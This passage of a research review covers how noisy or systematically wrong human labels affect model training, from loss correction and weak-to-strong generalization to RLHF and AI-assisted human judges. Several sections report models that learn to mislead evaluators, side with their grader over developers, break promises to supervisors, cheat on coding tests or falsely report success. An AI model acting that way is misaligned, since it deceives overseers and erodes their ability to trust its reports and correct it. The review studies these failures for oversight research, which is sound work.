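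A language model wrote all the messages and labels, and Khan and Misri stress that their results are not evidence about human labels. People's mistakes depend on the particular item, and neither kind of simulated error reproduces this. Even in the patterned condition, the right label was still the most common one for each kind of message, whereas most labels on a trap are wrong. Khan and Misri also cite NoiseBench, a study of finding names in text, in which real annotation errors were considerably harder to handle than simulated ones.

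### Correcting the loss when error rates are known

The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce. For a single item, it is usually −log of the probability that the model gave to the label. Loss correction changes what the model has to predict: instead of the true answer, it predicts what an error-prone annotator would probably write. If annotators are wrong 10% of the time and the model gives "duplicate" a probability of *p*, then

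P(label is "duplicate") = 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)

Suppose the model is 99% sure that two questions are duplicates, but the label is "not duplicate". The ordinary loss is −ln 0.01, or 4.6. With the correction, the chance of seeing this label is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108, so the loss falls to 2.2. Because the label is probably a mistake, the corrected loss pushes the model about 93% less strongly to change its answer. When there are more than two answers, or some mistakes are more common than others, a confusion matrix like Dawid and Skene's replaces the 0.9 and 0.1.

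If the error rates are right and apply equally to every item, then with enough data a model trained this way learns what it would have learned from true labels. But Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) point out in *REALM* that getting the rates normally requires a set of true labels or strong assumptions about the errors. Without true labels, the rates have to be estimated from how often annotators agree, which can overstate their average accuracy when they share errors.

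Knowing the exact average would not solve the problem either, and on traps it can make matters worse. Suppose the correction uses the right average accuracy of 80%, and the model can recognise traps, on which only 30% of labels are right. To fit those labels, the model needs a probability *p* for the true answer such that

0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.3

which gives *p* = 0.17. The model is now 83% confident in the wrong answer, compared with 70% if nobody had corrected the loss. The correction assumes that the labels are a blurred version of the truth, so it sharpens whatever pattern they contain, including a shared mistake.

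### Learning how reliable each annotator is

REALM, the method that Ghiasvand and colleagues propose, estimates error rates during training instead of requiring them in advance. It gives each annotator *i* a reliability β(*i*) between 0 and 1 and assumes that

P(annotator *i* gives label *y*) = β(*i*) × P(*y*) + (1 − β(*i*)) / *K*

where P(*y*) is the model's own probability for the answer and *K* is the number of options. In other words, the annotator sometimes gives the answer that the model is learning to give and otherwise guesses at random. On a yes/no item, an annotator with a reliability of 0.8 is right 90% of the time, since half of the guesses are right too.

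Training adjusts the annotators' estimated reliabilities together with the model. If one annotator's labels keep contradicting the rule that best fits everyone's labels, that annotator's estimated reliability falls and those labels influence the model less. The only information the method needs about the annotators is who gave each label. It works even when each item has only one label, in which case majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method have nothing to combine.

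Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on real crowd labels from four text-classification datasets. REALM helped most on WikiAttack, in which people judge whether a Wikipedia comment is a personal attack. With one label per comment, a mid-sized model scored 92.4% using REALM and 84.7% using ordinary training. Training on the reference labels gave 96.3%. With every annotator's label, REALM scored 93.5%, Dawid and Skene's method 91.6%, and majority voting 84.9%. On two other datasets, REALM beat the best alternative by 0.7 to 4.1 points.

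These gains are probably larger than they would be with an ordinary crowd. For each dataset, Ghiasvand and colleagues kept only the annotators who agreed most and least with the reference labels, such as the top and bottom 150 for WikiAttack. This guaranteed a wide spread in reliability, which REALM uses. On the fourth dataset, whose trained raters were of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

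The question-answering experiments with REALM used simulated annotators. In the hardest condition, one annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time. On PubMedQA, which has yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical research, the mid-sized model scored 51.8% with REALM, 40.6% with ordinary training and 61.0% with true labels.

REALM ranked the simulated annotators correctly on all five question-answering datasets, but its reliability estimates were poor when questions had only two options. On PIQA, a two-option test of practical knowledge, it estimated the 90%-accurate annotator's reliability at 0.28. This is a drawback for paraphrase, which is usually a yes/no task, although REALM improved accuracy on WikiAttack, another yes/no task.

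The assumption of random guessing matters more. Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated annotators with predictable errors, but none of their simulations includes questions that mislead every annotator. If the same questions mislead them all, no annotator stands out as unreliable for REALM to discount.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

A capable pretrained model may already be able to do a task better than its human labellers, in which case the labels only have to show which task to do. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2024), first released by OpenAI in 2023, tested this idea with a small model in place of the human supervisors. The other experiments described below also use a small model as the supervisor, so none of them measures what happens when the weak labels come from people.

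Burns and colleagues compare three models:

- The weak supervisor is a small model that they fine-tune on the reference labels for half of a dataset. It then labels the other half.
- The strong student is a much larger pretrained model that they fine-tune on the weak supervisor's labels.
- The strong ceiling is another copy of the large model, which they fine-tune on the reference labels.

They summarise the result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

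PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right on 70% of items, the student on 85% and the ceiling on 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 75%. A PGR of zero means the student is no better than its supervisor. A student with a high PGR can still make many mistakes. In this example, it makes 50% more errors than the ceiling.

#### Results on language tasks

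Burns and colleagues ran this experiment on 22 language datasets, which they turned into yes/no questions. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. The median PGR was about 25% when the smallest supervisor labelled data for GPT-4, and it was often above 50% for the largest students in general.

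The datasets include several for reading comprehension, such as BoolQ and MultiRC, and one for paraphrase, PAWS. But Burns and colleagues replaced the datasets' names with numbers in their plots for confidentiality, so readers can't separate the results for these two kinds of task from the rest.

The experiment also scores every model against the reference labels. The ceiling model can gain points by reproducing faulty labels, while a student that rejects them loses points, so that student's PGR is too low.

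#### The confidence loss

Plain training pushes the student to copy its supervisor, mistakes included. To counter this, Burns and colleagues add a confidence loss, which rewards the student for holding on to its own answers. The student trains towards a mixture of two targets:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

The training target combines the weak label, which is a probability, with the student's own answer, which is rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives a 30% probability that two sentences are paraphrases, and the student's answer rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student trains towards "yes" even though the supervisor's label favoured "no".

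At the start of training the student hasn't yet learned what the task is, so α begins at zero and rises over the first fifth of training. Half of the items in each dataset have the answer "yes", so the rounding counts the more likely half of each batch as "yes". Someone with an unbalanced dataset would have to estimate the proportion of "yes" answers from the weak labels.

This loss raised the median PGR for GPT-4 with the smallest supervisor from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped much less when student and supervisor were similar in size, and it lowered accuracy on some datasets. The method assumes that when a student's confident predictions differ from its supervisor's labels, the predictions are usually correct. If the student makes a systematic error with confidence, the loss reinforces it.

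#### Results on reward modelling

The results were much worse for reward models, which predict people's preferences. On data that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students typically recovered about 10% of the gap and rarely more than 20%. First training the student on the conversations without the human ratings raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

The reference labels here are human preferences, so even a model with a PGR of 100% would only predict what raters approve of, whether or not they are right to approve.

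### Would students copy human errors?

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic because human errors could be easier to imitate than a small model's errors. Language models learn from human writing and may become very good at predicting what people will say. A student model could then learn to predict the annotator's answer without using the information it has about the correct one.

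Their students copied some of the supervisor's mistakes, since they agreed with the supervisor more often than it was right. For large students with small supervisors, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR on language tasks by about 15 points, but finding that moment requires true labels.

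Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. Stronger models may be better at ignoring bad labels, or large models may have trouble predicting small models' mistakes. If the second explanation is right, the result gives little reason to expect large models to avoid copying human mistakes.

Further experiments support the second concern. Burns and colleagues built supervisors for SciQ, a set of science questions, whose errors the student could reproduce exactly because each supervisor used part of the student's internal representation of the question. The student was barely more accurate than these supervisors. When the labels contained the same number of random errors, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

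In another test, they put all the errors on the longest items, and the student learned these errors faster than it had learned a small model's errors. Annotators who skim long passages could produce a similar pattern of errors.

The most extreme version added a sentence to every item giving the supervisor's answer, so copying the supervisor required no skill. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss.

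There is also some evidence that a student model can learn people's mistakes from their labels. In Nahum and colleagues' data, DeBERTa, which had trained on the datasets' own labels, repeated far more of the label errors than GPT-4, which had not, though the models differ in other ways too. Burns and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which children of about eight or nine supervise the strongest models.

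Their other main worry is that the large models' pretraining data probably included many of these tasks, or something close to them, which may make the relevant knowledge unusually easy to elicit. Such exposure does not explain the whole effect, because an experiment with image models pretrained without labels still gave a PGR of 42% to 58%.

### Whether more weak labels would close the gap

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, under certain assumptions, developers cannot close the remaining gap by collecting more weak labels. Under those assumptions, the gap does not come only from having too little data.

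They assume that a pretrained model contains several ways of answering, which they call latent concepts, and only needs to learn how often to use each one. In the Quora data, one concept could be "the questions mean the same thing" and another "the same page of answers would serve both". The model can already apply both rules but has not learned which one the dataset follows.

In this framework, training on weak labels combines information from the pretrained model, which uses the concepts in the wrong proportions, with information from the labels, which contain the supervisor's bias. More data gives a more precise estimate of both sources but corrects neither error, so the student converges on an answer that is still inaccurate.

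Somerstep and colleagues also analyse label refinement, in which the strong model reads some weakly labelled examples and then writes new labels itself. If *k* stands for a concept, the new labels follow

P(new label *y*) = sum over *k* of P(*y* given *k*) × P(model infers *k*)

The strong model can apply each concept correctly, but it has to infer the right one from flawed examples. If it infers Quora's rule 90% of the time and the stricter rule 10% of the time, a tenth of the new labels follow the stricter rule. Relabelling a million more pairs the same way doesn't change that share. Fewer than a tenth of the labels will be wrong, because the two rules agree on many pairs.

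The paper describes another procedure that does reach the right answer as data grows, but its inventors present it as a proof that improvement is possible and doubt that it is practical for real tasks. The negative result also shows only that some gap remains. The gap could be small, and students can still beat their supervisors, as they did in Burns and colleagues' experiments. Other theorists whom Somerstep and colleagues cite have shown that weak labels can be enough under different assumptions, for instance when the pretrained model's internal representation is already close to the one the task needs. A proof can't settle the dispute, because it is about which assumptions describe real models.

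### Choosing which weak labels to trust

Two methods from 2026 use true labels from other datasets. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) uses them to learn when the student doesn't need its supervisor. The student answers questions from a dataset with known answers, such as school science questions, and a classifier learns to predict which ones the student gets right.

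On the new task, the student keeps its own answer as the label whenever the classifier estimates that the answer has more than an 80% chance of being right. Otherwise it uses a mix of 90% the weak label and 10% a weighted average of the labels of similar questions.

Lang and colleagues report separate results for reading comprehension on BoolQ and CosmosQA, whose questions about a short text require common sense. The student model had 14 billion parameters, and the supervisor was either GPT-2 or the larger Qwen-1.8B. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

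| | BoolQ, GPT-2 | CosmosQA, GPT-2 | BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 64.9 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| Student, plain training | 65.9 | 72.0 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Student, confidence loss | 62.2 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 81.3 |
| Student, selective method | 68.6 | 75.1 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| Student, reference labels | 89.9 | 89.7 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

The selective method did best in all four cases, but it recovered only 15% to 45% of the gap. On BoolQ with the better supervisor, it beat the next-best method by 0.06 points. The confidence loss did much worse here than the median in Burns and colleagues' experiments, and with GPT-2 as supervisor on BoolQ it left the student less accurate than GPT-2. These results make it risky to assume that the confidence loss will work on a given reading task, though they don't contradict Burns and colleagues' results, because the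 models are different.

The selective method assumes that the classifier can identify which questions in a new dataset the student can answer correctly. It makes no particular assumption about the supervisor's errors on questions where the student keeps its own answer. However, a confident misreading by the student could pass the classifier's check and become a training label.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, looked at the supervisor instead. They recorded a small model's internal activity at the last word of each answer and trained a second network to predict from this whether the answer was right. They trained this network on MMLU, where they had the correct answers, and applied it to five other multiple-choice datasets. They then trained the student only on the weak labels that the network scored highest.

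| Average accuracy on five datasets | OLMo2-13B as student | Qwen3-14B as student |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Student before training | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Student, randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| Student, trusted weak labels | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| Student, true labels | 81.2 | 87.0 |

Trusted weak labels were about as good as true labels for both students. The difference was not statistically significant in five of the eight combinations of supervisor and student, while trusted labels did better in one and true labels in two. This is because the student was training on almost clean data, as 98% of the Qwen supervisor's labels that passed the filter were correct.

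Both students were already far more accurate than their supervisors before training. Qwen3-14B gained 6.6 points even from randomly chosen labels from a supervisor that was right only about half the time. It probably learned little about the world from these labels and more about how to answer this kind of question, which fits the idea that weak labels can bring out knowledge a model already has.

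The method assumes that a supervisor's internal activity differs between right and wrong answers, and that this difference carries over to new datasets. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the difference carried over between multiple-choice datasets but became less reliable when the task format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

Human annotators have no such record of internal activity for a network to read, so the nearest substitute would be their stated confidence. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues selected labels by the small model's confidence, OLMo2-13B reached only 75.1%, barely more than with random selection. Confidence would be no more reliable in a hurried reader of the story about Susan's party, who may be quite sure, wrongly, that the sick friend never recovered.

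## When training rewards what annotators wrongly approve

When a model trains on fixed labels, the only annotator mistakes it learns from are those already in the labels. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores come from people or from a reward model that imitates them. The model may then produce wrong answers that no annotator ever wrote but that annotators would approve, and training will reinforce those answers.

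### The selection argument

The worry about this kind of training comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Annotators err in predictable ways.
2. A capable model can learn to predict those errors.
3. Reward training favours whatever annotators approve, whether or not it is correct.
4. So where looking right and being right come apart, training selects answers that look right.

There is good evidence that annotators err predictably. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the assertiveness and complexity of texts and found that assertiveness strongly biased people's judgments of whether the texts were factual. They also give preliminary evidence that training on preference scores disproportionately increases the assertiveness of a model's outputs, as we would expect if training rewards what annotators wrongly approve.

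Models can also learn annotators' errors, as the fine-tuned DeBERTa did in Nahum and colleagues' data. If a model sometimes writes an assertive wrong answer and earns a high score, training makes such answers more likely, even if the model hasn't learned which errors annotators make. But a model that can predict those errors can exploit them on questions it has never seen.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, put the argument in its most pessimistic form in 2022. He wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a model that learns accurately from their feedback learns a distorted version of what they want, because the best predictor of their ratings must also predict their mistakes. Yudkowsky concluded that a system that perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the raters. His conclusion assumes a far more powerful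 system than any in the experiments below, and the selection argument can be right even if that conclusion is wrong.

Neural networks tolerate a great deal of random label noise, but not mistakes that most annotators share. A network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong label. A few bad ratings should therefore do only a little harm if the errors are random.

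### Choosing the best of ten

Suppose a model answers a question about a long story and explains its answer. Of its attempts, 80% are right, 18% are mistakes that the judge notices, and 2% are persuasive mistakes that the judge rates higher than a right answer. The model writes ten attempts and the judge keeps the highest-rated one.

The judge will choose a persuasive mistake whenever the ten attempts include at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. That is about nine times the 2% chance that a random attempt is a mistake the judge approves.

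| Attempts to choose from | Right | Plain mistake | Persuasive mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 93.5% | 0.6% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 81.7% | under 0.1% | 18.3% |
| 50 | 36.4% | under 0.1% | 63.6% |

Picking the highest-rated of a few attempts helps because it weeds out plain mistakes. With twelve or more attempts, though, the chosen answer is right less often than a random one. The judge's ratings keep rising, so someone who watched only the ratings would see steady improvement. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, though it works by making highly rated answers more probable instead of picking one from a list.

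A judge who prefers persuasive mistakes to right answers is much more dangerous than one who merely can't tell them apart. If the judge rated the two equally and broke ties at random, the answer chosen from ten attempts would be a mistake only 2.4% of the time.

The harm from reward training also depends on the task. A model that answers a paraphrase item with only "yes" or "no" has no way to persuade annotators, so reward training should do about as much harm as training on the same annotators' labels. Explanations, summaries and long answers give a model much more room to persuade them.

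Developers usually limit how far training can move a model by lowering its reward as its answers become less like the original model's. In 2020, OpenAI researchers varied the strength of this penalty while training a model to summarise text. People liked the summaries more after mild training, but less when a weak penalty let the model move far from its starting point, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. This supports using a penalty to limit the harm from errors in the reward model's imitation of people, but it doesn't show that a penalty would prevent answers that people themselves wrongly like. The original model learned from internet text, which is full of persuasive nonsense, so training can produce a model that misleads people without moving it far from the original.

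*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) proves a version of the argument for raters who see only part of what a system does. The proof assumes that raters tend to prefer the behaviour they believe is better. Under certain conditions, RLHF must then produce a system that makes its performance look better than it is, makes extra effort to impress the raters, or both.

### Approval and accuracy on QuALITY and APPS

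*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument with human judges. It compared each of two small models before and after RLHF, one on QuALITY and the other on APPS, a set of programming problems.

For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was right, with access to the story. For APPS, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions per task and did not tell the evaluators which version of the model had produced an output.

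The researchers trained the QuALITY model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For APPS, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks that evaluators tended to write.

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
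|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The evaluators approved more outputs because they approved more wrong ones. With the task-specific reward, they became less accurate than a coin toss. They had not been much better than that before, which is unsurprising because they had only three minutes to check a long story.

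The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. The evaluators didn't become lazier either. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs on APPS.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy rose and approval of wrong answers increased much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

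#### What the models could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found two problems with the QuALITY experiments. The reward models scored each argument without seeing the story, and the model in training saw only the first 482 tokens of each story because the software cut off the rest. Using GPT-4o to assess the shortened stories, they estimated that about 86–88% did not contain enough information to answer the questions.

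With the general reward, accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, on questions where guessing gives 50%. The model had almost no way to earn a reward by answering correctly, so it could only learn to make its answers sound correct.

Chandna and colleagues repeated this version of the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason step by step. They also gave both the model and the reward model the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

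Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply that appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They point out that training software often cuts long texts short, and that a reward model without the story stands in for people who have no time to read it.

The reply is reasonable about the judge, since the problem is that supervisors can't check a long text. It is not reasonable about the model, because a model that outperforms its supervisors can normally see the text it answers questions about. The most informative test would give the whole story to the model but not to the judge, and neither team ran it. Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human study, so the 28% of answers still wrong after their training may have become more convincing.

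The APPS result holds up better. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The result's main weakness is that it comes from only ten evaluators and barely reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049).

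### Siding with the grader in a larger training run

Wen and colleagues' two models each had about seven billion parameters and are now old. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied o3, a much more capable OpenAI model. They tested four versions saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, to find out whether the model was doing what its developers and users wanted or what its grader rewarded. The model's ordinary behaviour can't settle this, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want.

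To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through training. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy uses single quotation marks much more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's. They repeated the test with two other coding style choices, and with users and a fictional EU law in place of the leadership.

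Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. Results changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and the leadership.

Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its task only by using it.

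| Share of promises broken | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise about as often after it was taught that the grader rewards finishing the task as it had before it trained on any documents. Its behaviour changed much more when it was taught that the grader rewards honesty. It was able to keep its promises, and mostly did when it believed that doing so earned the reward.

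This is stronger evidence than the QuALITY experiment provides that reinforcement learning can make a model follow its grader specifically, but it comes from a single run of one model family. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a negative result on another model would be hard to interpret.

The grader in these documents was an automated program, and the tasks involved code. A model that adjusts to whatever it believes the grader rewards could presumably adjust to a human grader's known mistakes too, but Højmark and colleagues did not test that.

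### Modelling when annotators are unreliable

If reward models go wrong because they treat every human choice as equally trustworthy, one remedy is to tell them which choices to distrust. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, do this by changing the formula behind most reward models, known as the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer a score *s* and assumes that

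P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(*s*(A) − *s*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The predicted probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 50% when the two answers' scores are equal and 88% when A's score is two points higher. Training adjusts the scores to best fit the annotators' choices. If annotators usually prefer a confident false answer to a cautious true one, the false answer gets the higher score.

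Singhal and colleagues adjust the formula for how closely an annotator's choice is likely to match what they value. Someone who values accuracy may still choose the false answer because they lack the knowledge or time to recognise it. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those built with existing methods.

The difficulty lies in knowing how reliable the annotators are. A simple formula of the same general kind, which *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes, makes this easy to see:

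P(annotator prefers A to B) = *q* × σ(*s*(A) − *s*(B)) + (1 − *q*) × σ(*s*(B) − *s*(A))

Here *q* is the probability that the annotator reports the preference implied by the scores instead of its opposite. Suppose A is the right answer to a trap question and 70% of annotators choose B. The conclusion depends entirely on the value of *q* the developer chooses.

| Assumed reliability *q* | Implied probability that B is the better answer |
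|---|---|
| 100% (the ordinary model) | 70% |
| 80% (the annotators' true average) | 83% |
| 30% (their true reliability on traps) | 0% |

Using the correct average makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer, as it did with loss correction. The remedy works only if the developer knows in advance which kinds of comparison the annotators get wrong more often than right.

The annotators' choices can't provide that knowledge. Replacing *q* with 1 − *q* and swapping the two scores leaves the formula unchanged, so "B is better and the annotators are reliable" fits the data as well as "A is better and the annotators are usually wrong". Some methods estimate each annotator's reliability along with the scores, and can detect a person who consistently prefers the worse option. Like REALM, though, they can't detect a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

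So the knowledge has to come from elsewhere, such as expert-checked comparisons or experiments like the one on assertiveness. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modelling what evaluators believe an AI system has done, and works out when their feedback still leaves their values ambiguous. It also describes a way to use a less precise model of those beliefs, though its practical proposal is preliminary.

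Other recent methods treat disagreement as a warning sign. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable annotators are and gives more weight to preferences they agree on. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) lowers the reward wherever annotators' ratings vary or the system's own estimates conflict. This reduced exploitation of faulty rewards by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds with simulated annotators.

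Singha states that the method assumes the reward is more likely to be wrong where uncertainty is greater. Shared errors can reverse this, because a question that misleads nearly everyone produces little disagreement.

### Mistakes that survive review

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute apply the selection argument to plans to have AI agents do a growing share of AI safety research while people review the results. They argue that even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work, training will concentrate the agents' mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, because it removes the mistakes that reviewers notice but not the ones they miss, which don't lower the reward.

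Training can reduce an agent's mistakes while lowering the share of them that reviewers catch. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and reviewers would catch 80 of them. Training then removes 60 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The agent now makes 40 mistakes and reviewers miss the same 20, so the research has improved, but the reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 80% to 50%. If they find 20 mistakes and still believe they catch 80%, they will think they missed five when they missed 20.

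Concentration therefore makes people overconfident in the research without making the research worse. The number of hidden mistakes would grow only if training also produced new persuasive ones, as in the example with ten attempts. Bowkis and colleagues think mistakes could become harder to spot over time.

Bowkis and colleagues have only weak evidence that training shifts models' errors towards those that reviewers miss. They cite models that produced convincing but false proofs, oversold unfinished work or exploited faulty tests. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. These figures show that capable models make serious errors and sometimes misreport their work, but not that training caused such a shift. Testing that would require the same reviewers to check a model's work before and after training.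 Bowkis and colleagues also acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

Wen and colleagues' measurements come closer, because they compare how often people approved wrong answers to the same questions before and after training. Bowkis and colleagues suggest further tests on tasks that experts can judge easily but other people can't, with the experts' verdicts serving as the true labels. They also suggest having one team hide errors in research papers while another team, helped by AI agents, tries to find them.

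In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose mistakes that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in safety research, a mistaken assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. They don't think training on more human feedback would solve this, because human approval isn't a reliable sign that such an assessment is correct. They suggest instead training agents on easier tasks and hoping the skill carries over to harder ones, or breaking hard judgments into parts that people can check, as in debate.

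## Human judges helped by an AI assistant

Reviewers miss mistakes because they lack the time or knowledge to find them. An AI assistant can help by answering questions, finding the relevant lines in a long text or listing possible faults, while a person still makes the final decision. But the assistant can make mistakes too, and if it is the same model as the one under review, it may repeat the mistake it is supposed to help find.

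### Sandwiching

To test an assistant, experimenters need questions whose true answers they can find out but the participants can't. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. Participants who are worse at the task than the model try to get reliable answers out of it, while experts who are better than the model are allowed only to check the results at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting clinicians or medical texts.

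During the experiment, the participants are in the same position as someone supervising a model that no expert can check. Afterwards, the experts can identify what the participants missed. A dataset's reference labels can replace the experts, which makes the design much cheaper. Researchers can also make ordinary readers the weaker party by hiding part of the text or giving them too little time to read it.

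Anthropic ran an early version of this experiment in 2022, in a project led by Samuel Bowman. Participants answered four-option questions from MMLU or QuALITY and could chat freely with a 52-billion-parameter model. Many MMLU questions need specialist knowledge. QuALITY questions are about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
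|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Vote of four people alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people working with the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result alone. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain because each condition had only four people and 100 questions.

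The researchers hired five people per task and dropped one from each group for doing too well alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). The design needs participants who are weaker than the model, but dropping the strongest also removes people whom the assistant might not have helped. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model. Supervisors whose annotators make unknown errors don't get this feedback. The feedback doesn't seem to have mattered much here, as accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

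Assistance also left people overconfident. When the four assisted participants' combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, their answer was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

These scores don't show whether participants noticed the model's mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts for signs that they had. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they didn't consult the model. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the others.

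Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and defers on the rest to a model that is right 75% of the time. Together they get

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 85%

Together, the person and the model score ten points higher than the model alone, but on the 60% of questions where the person needs help, they catch none of the model's errors. The whole gain comes from questions the person could have answered unaided, so it disappears as the model learns what the person already knows.

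| Model's accuracy where the person knows the answer | Model's accuracy elsewhere | Model alone | Person and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 85% |
| 95% | 75% | 83% | 85% |
| 100% | 75% | 85% | 85% |

Anthropic's MMLU scores fit this explanation surprisingly well. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would score about 57%, which is what the participants scored alone. If they had used the model's answers for the other 57% of questions, and the model was right on 57.2% of those, they would have scored 75.6%. They actually scored 75.4% with the model's help. The close match is partly luck, since the model was probably less accurate on the questions that people found hard.

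The message counts are weaker evidence because people ask more about harder questions, and they would do so even if every message improved their chances of being right.

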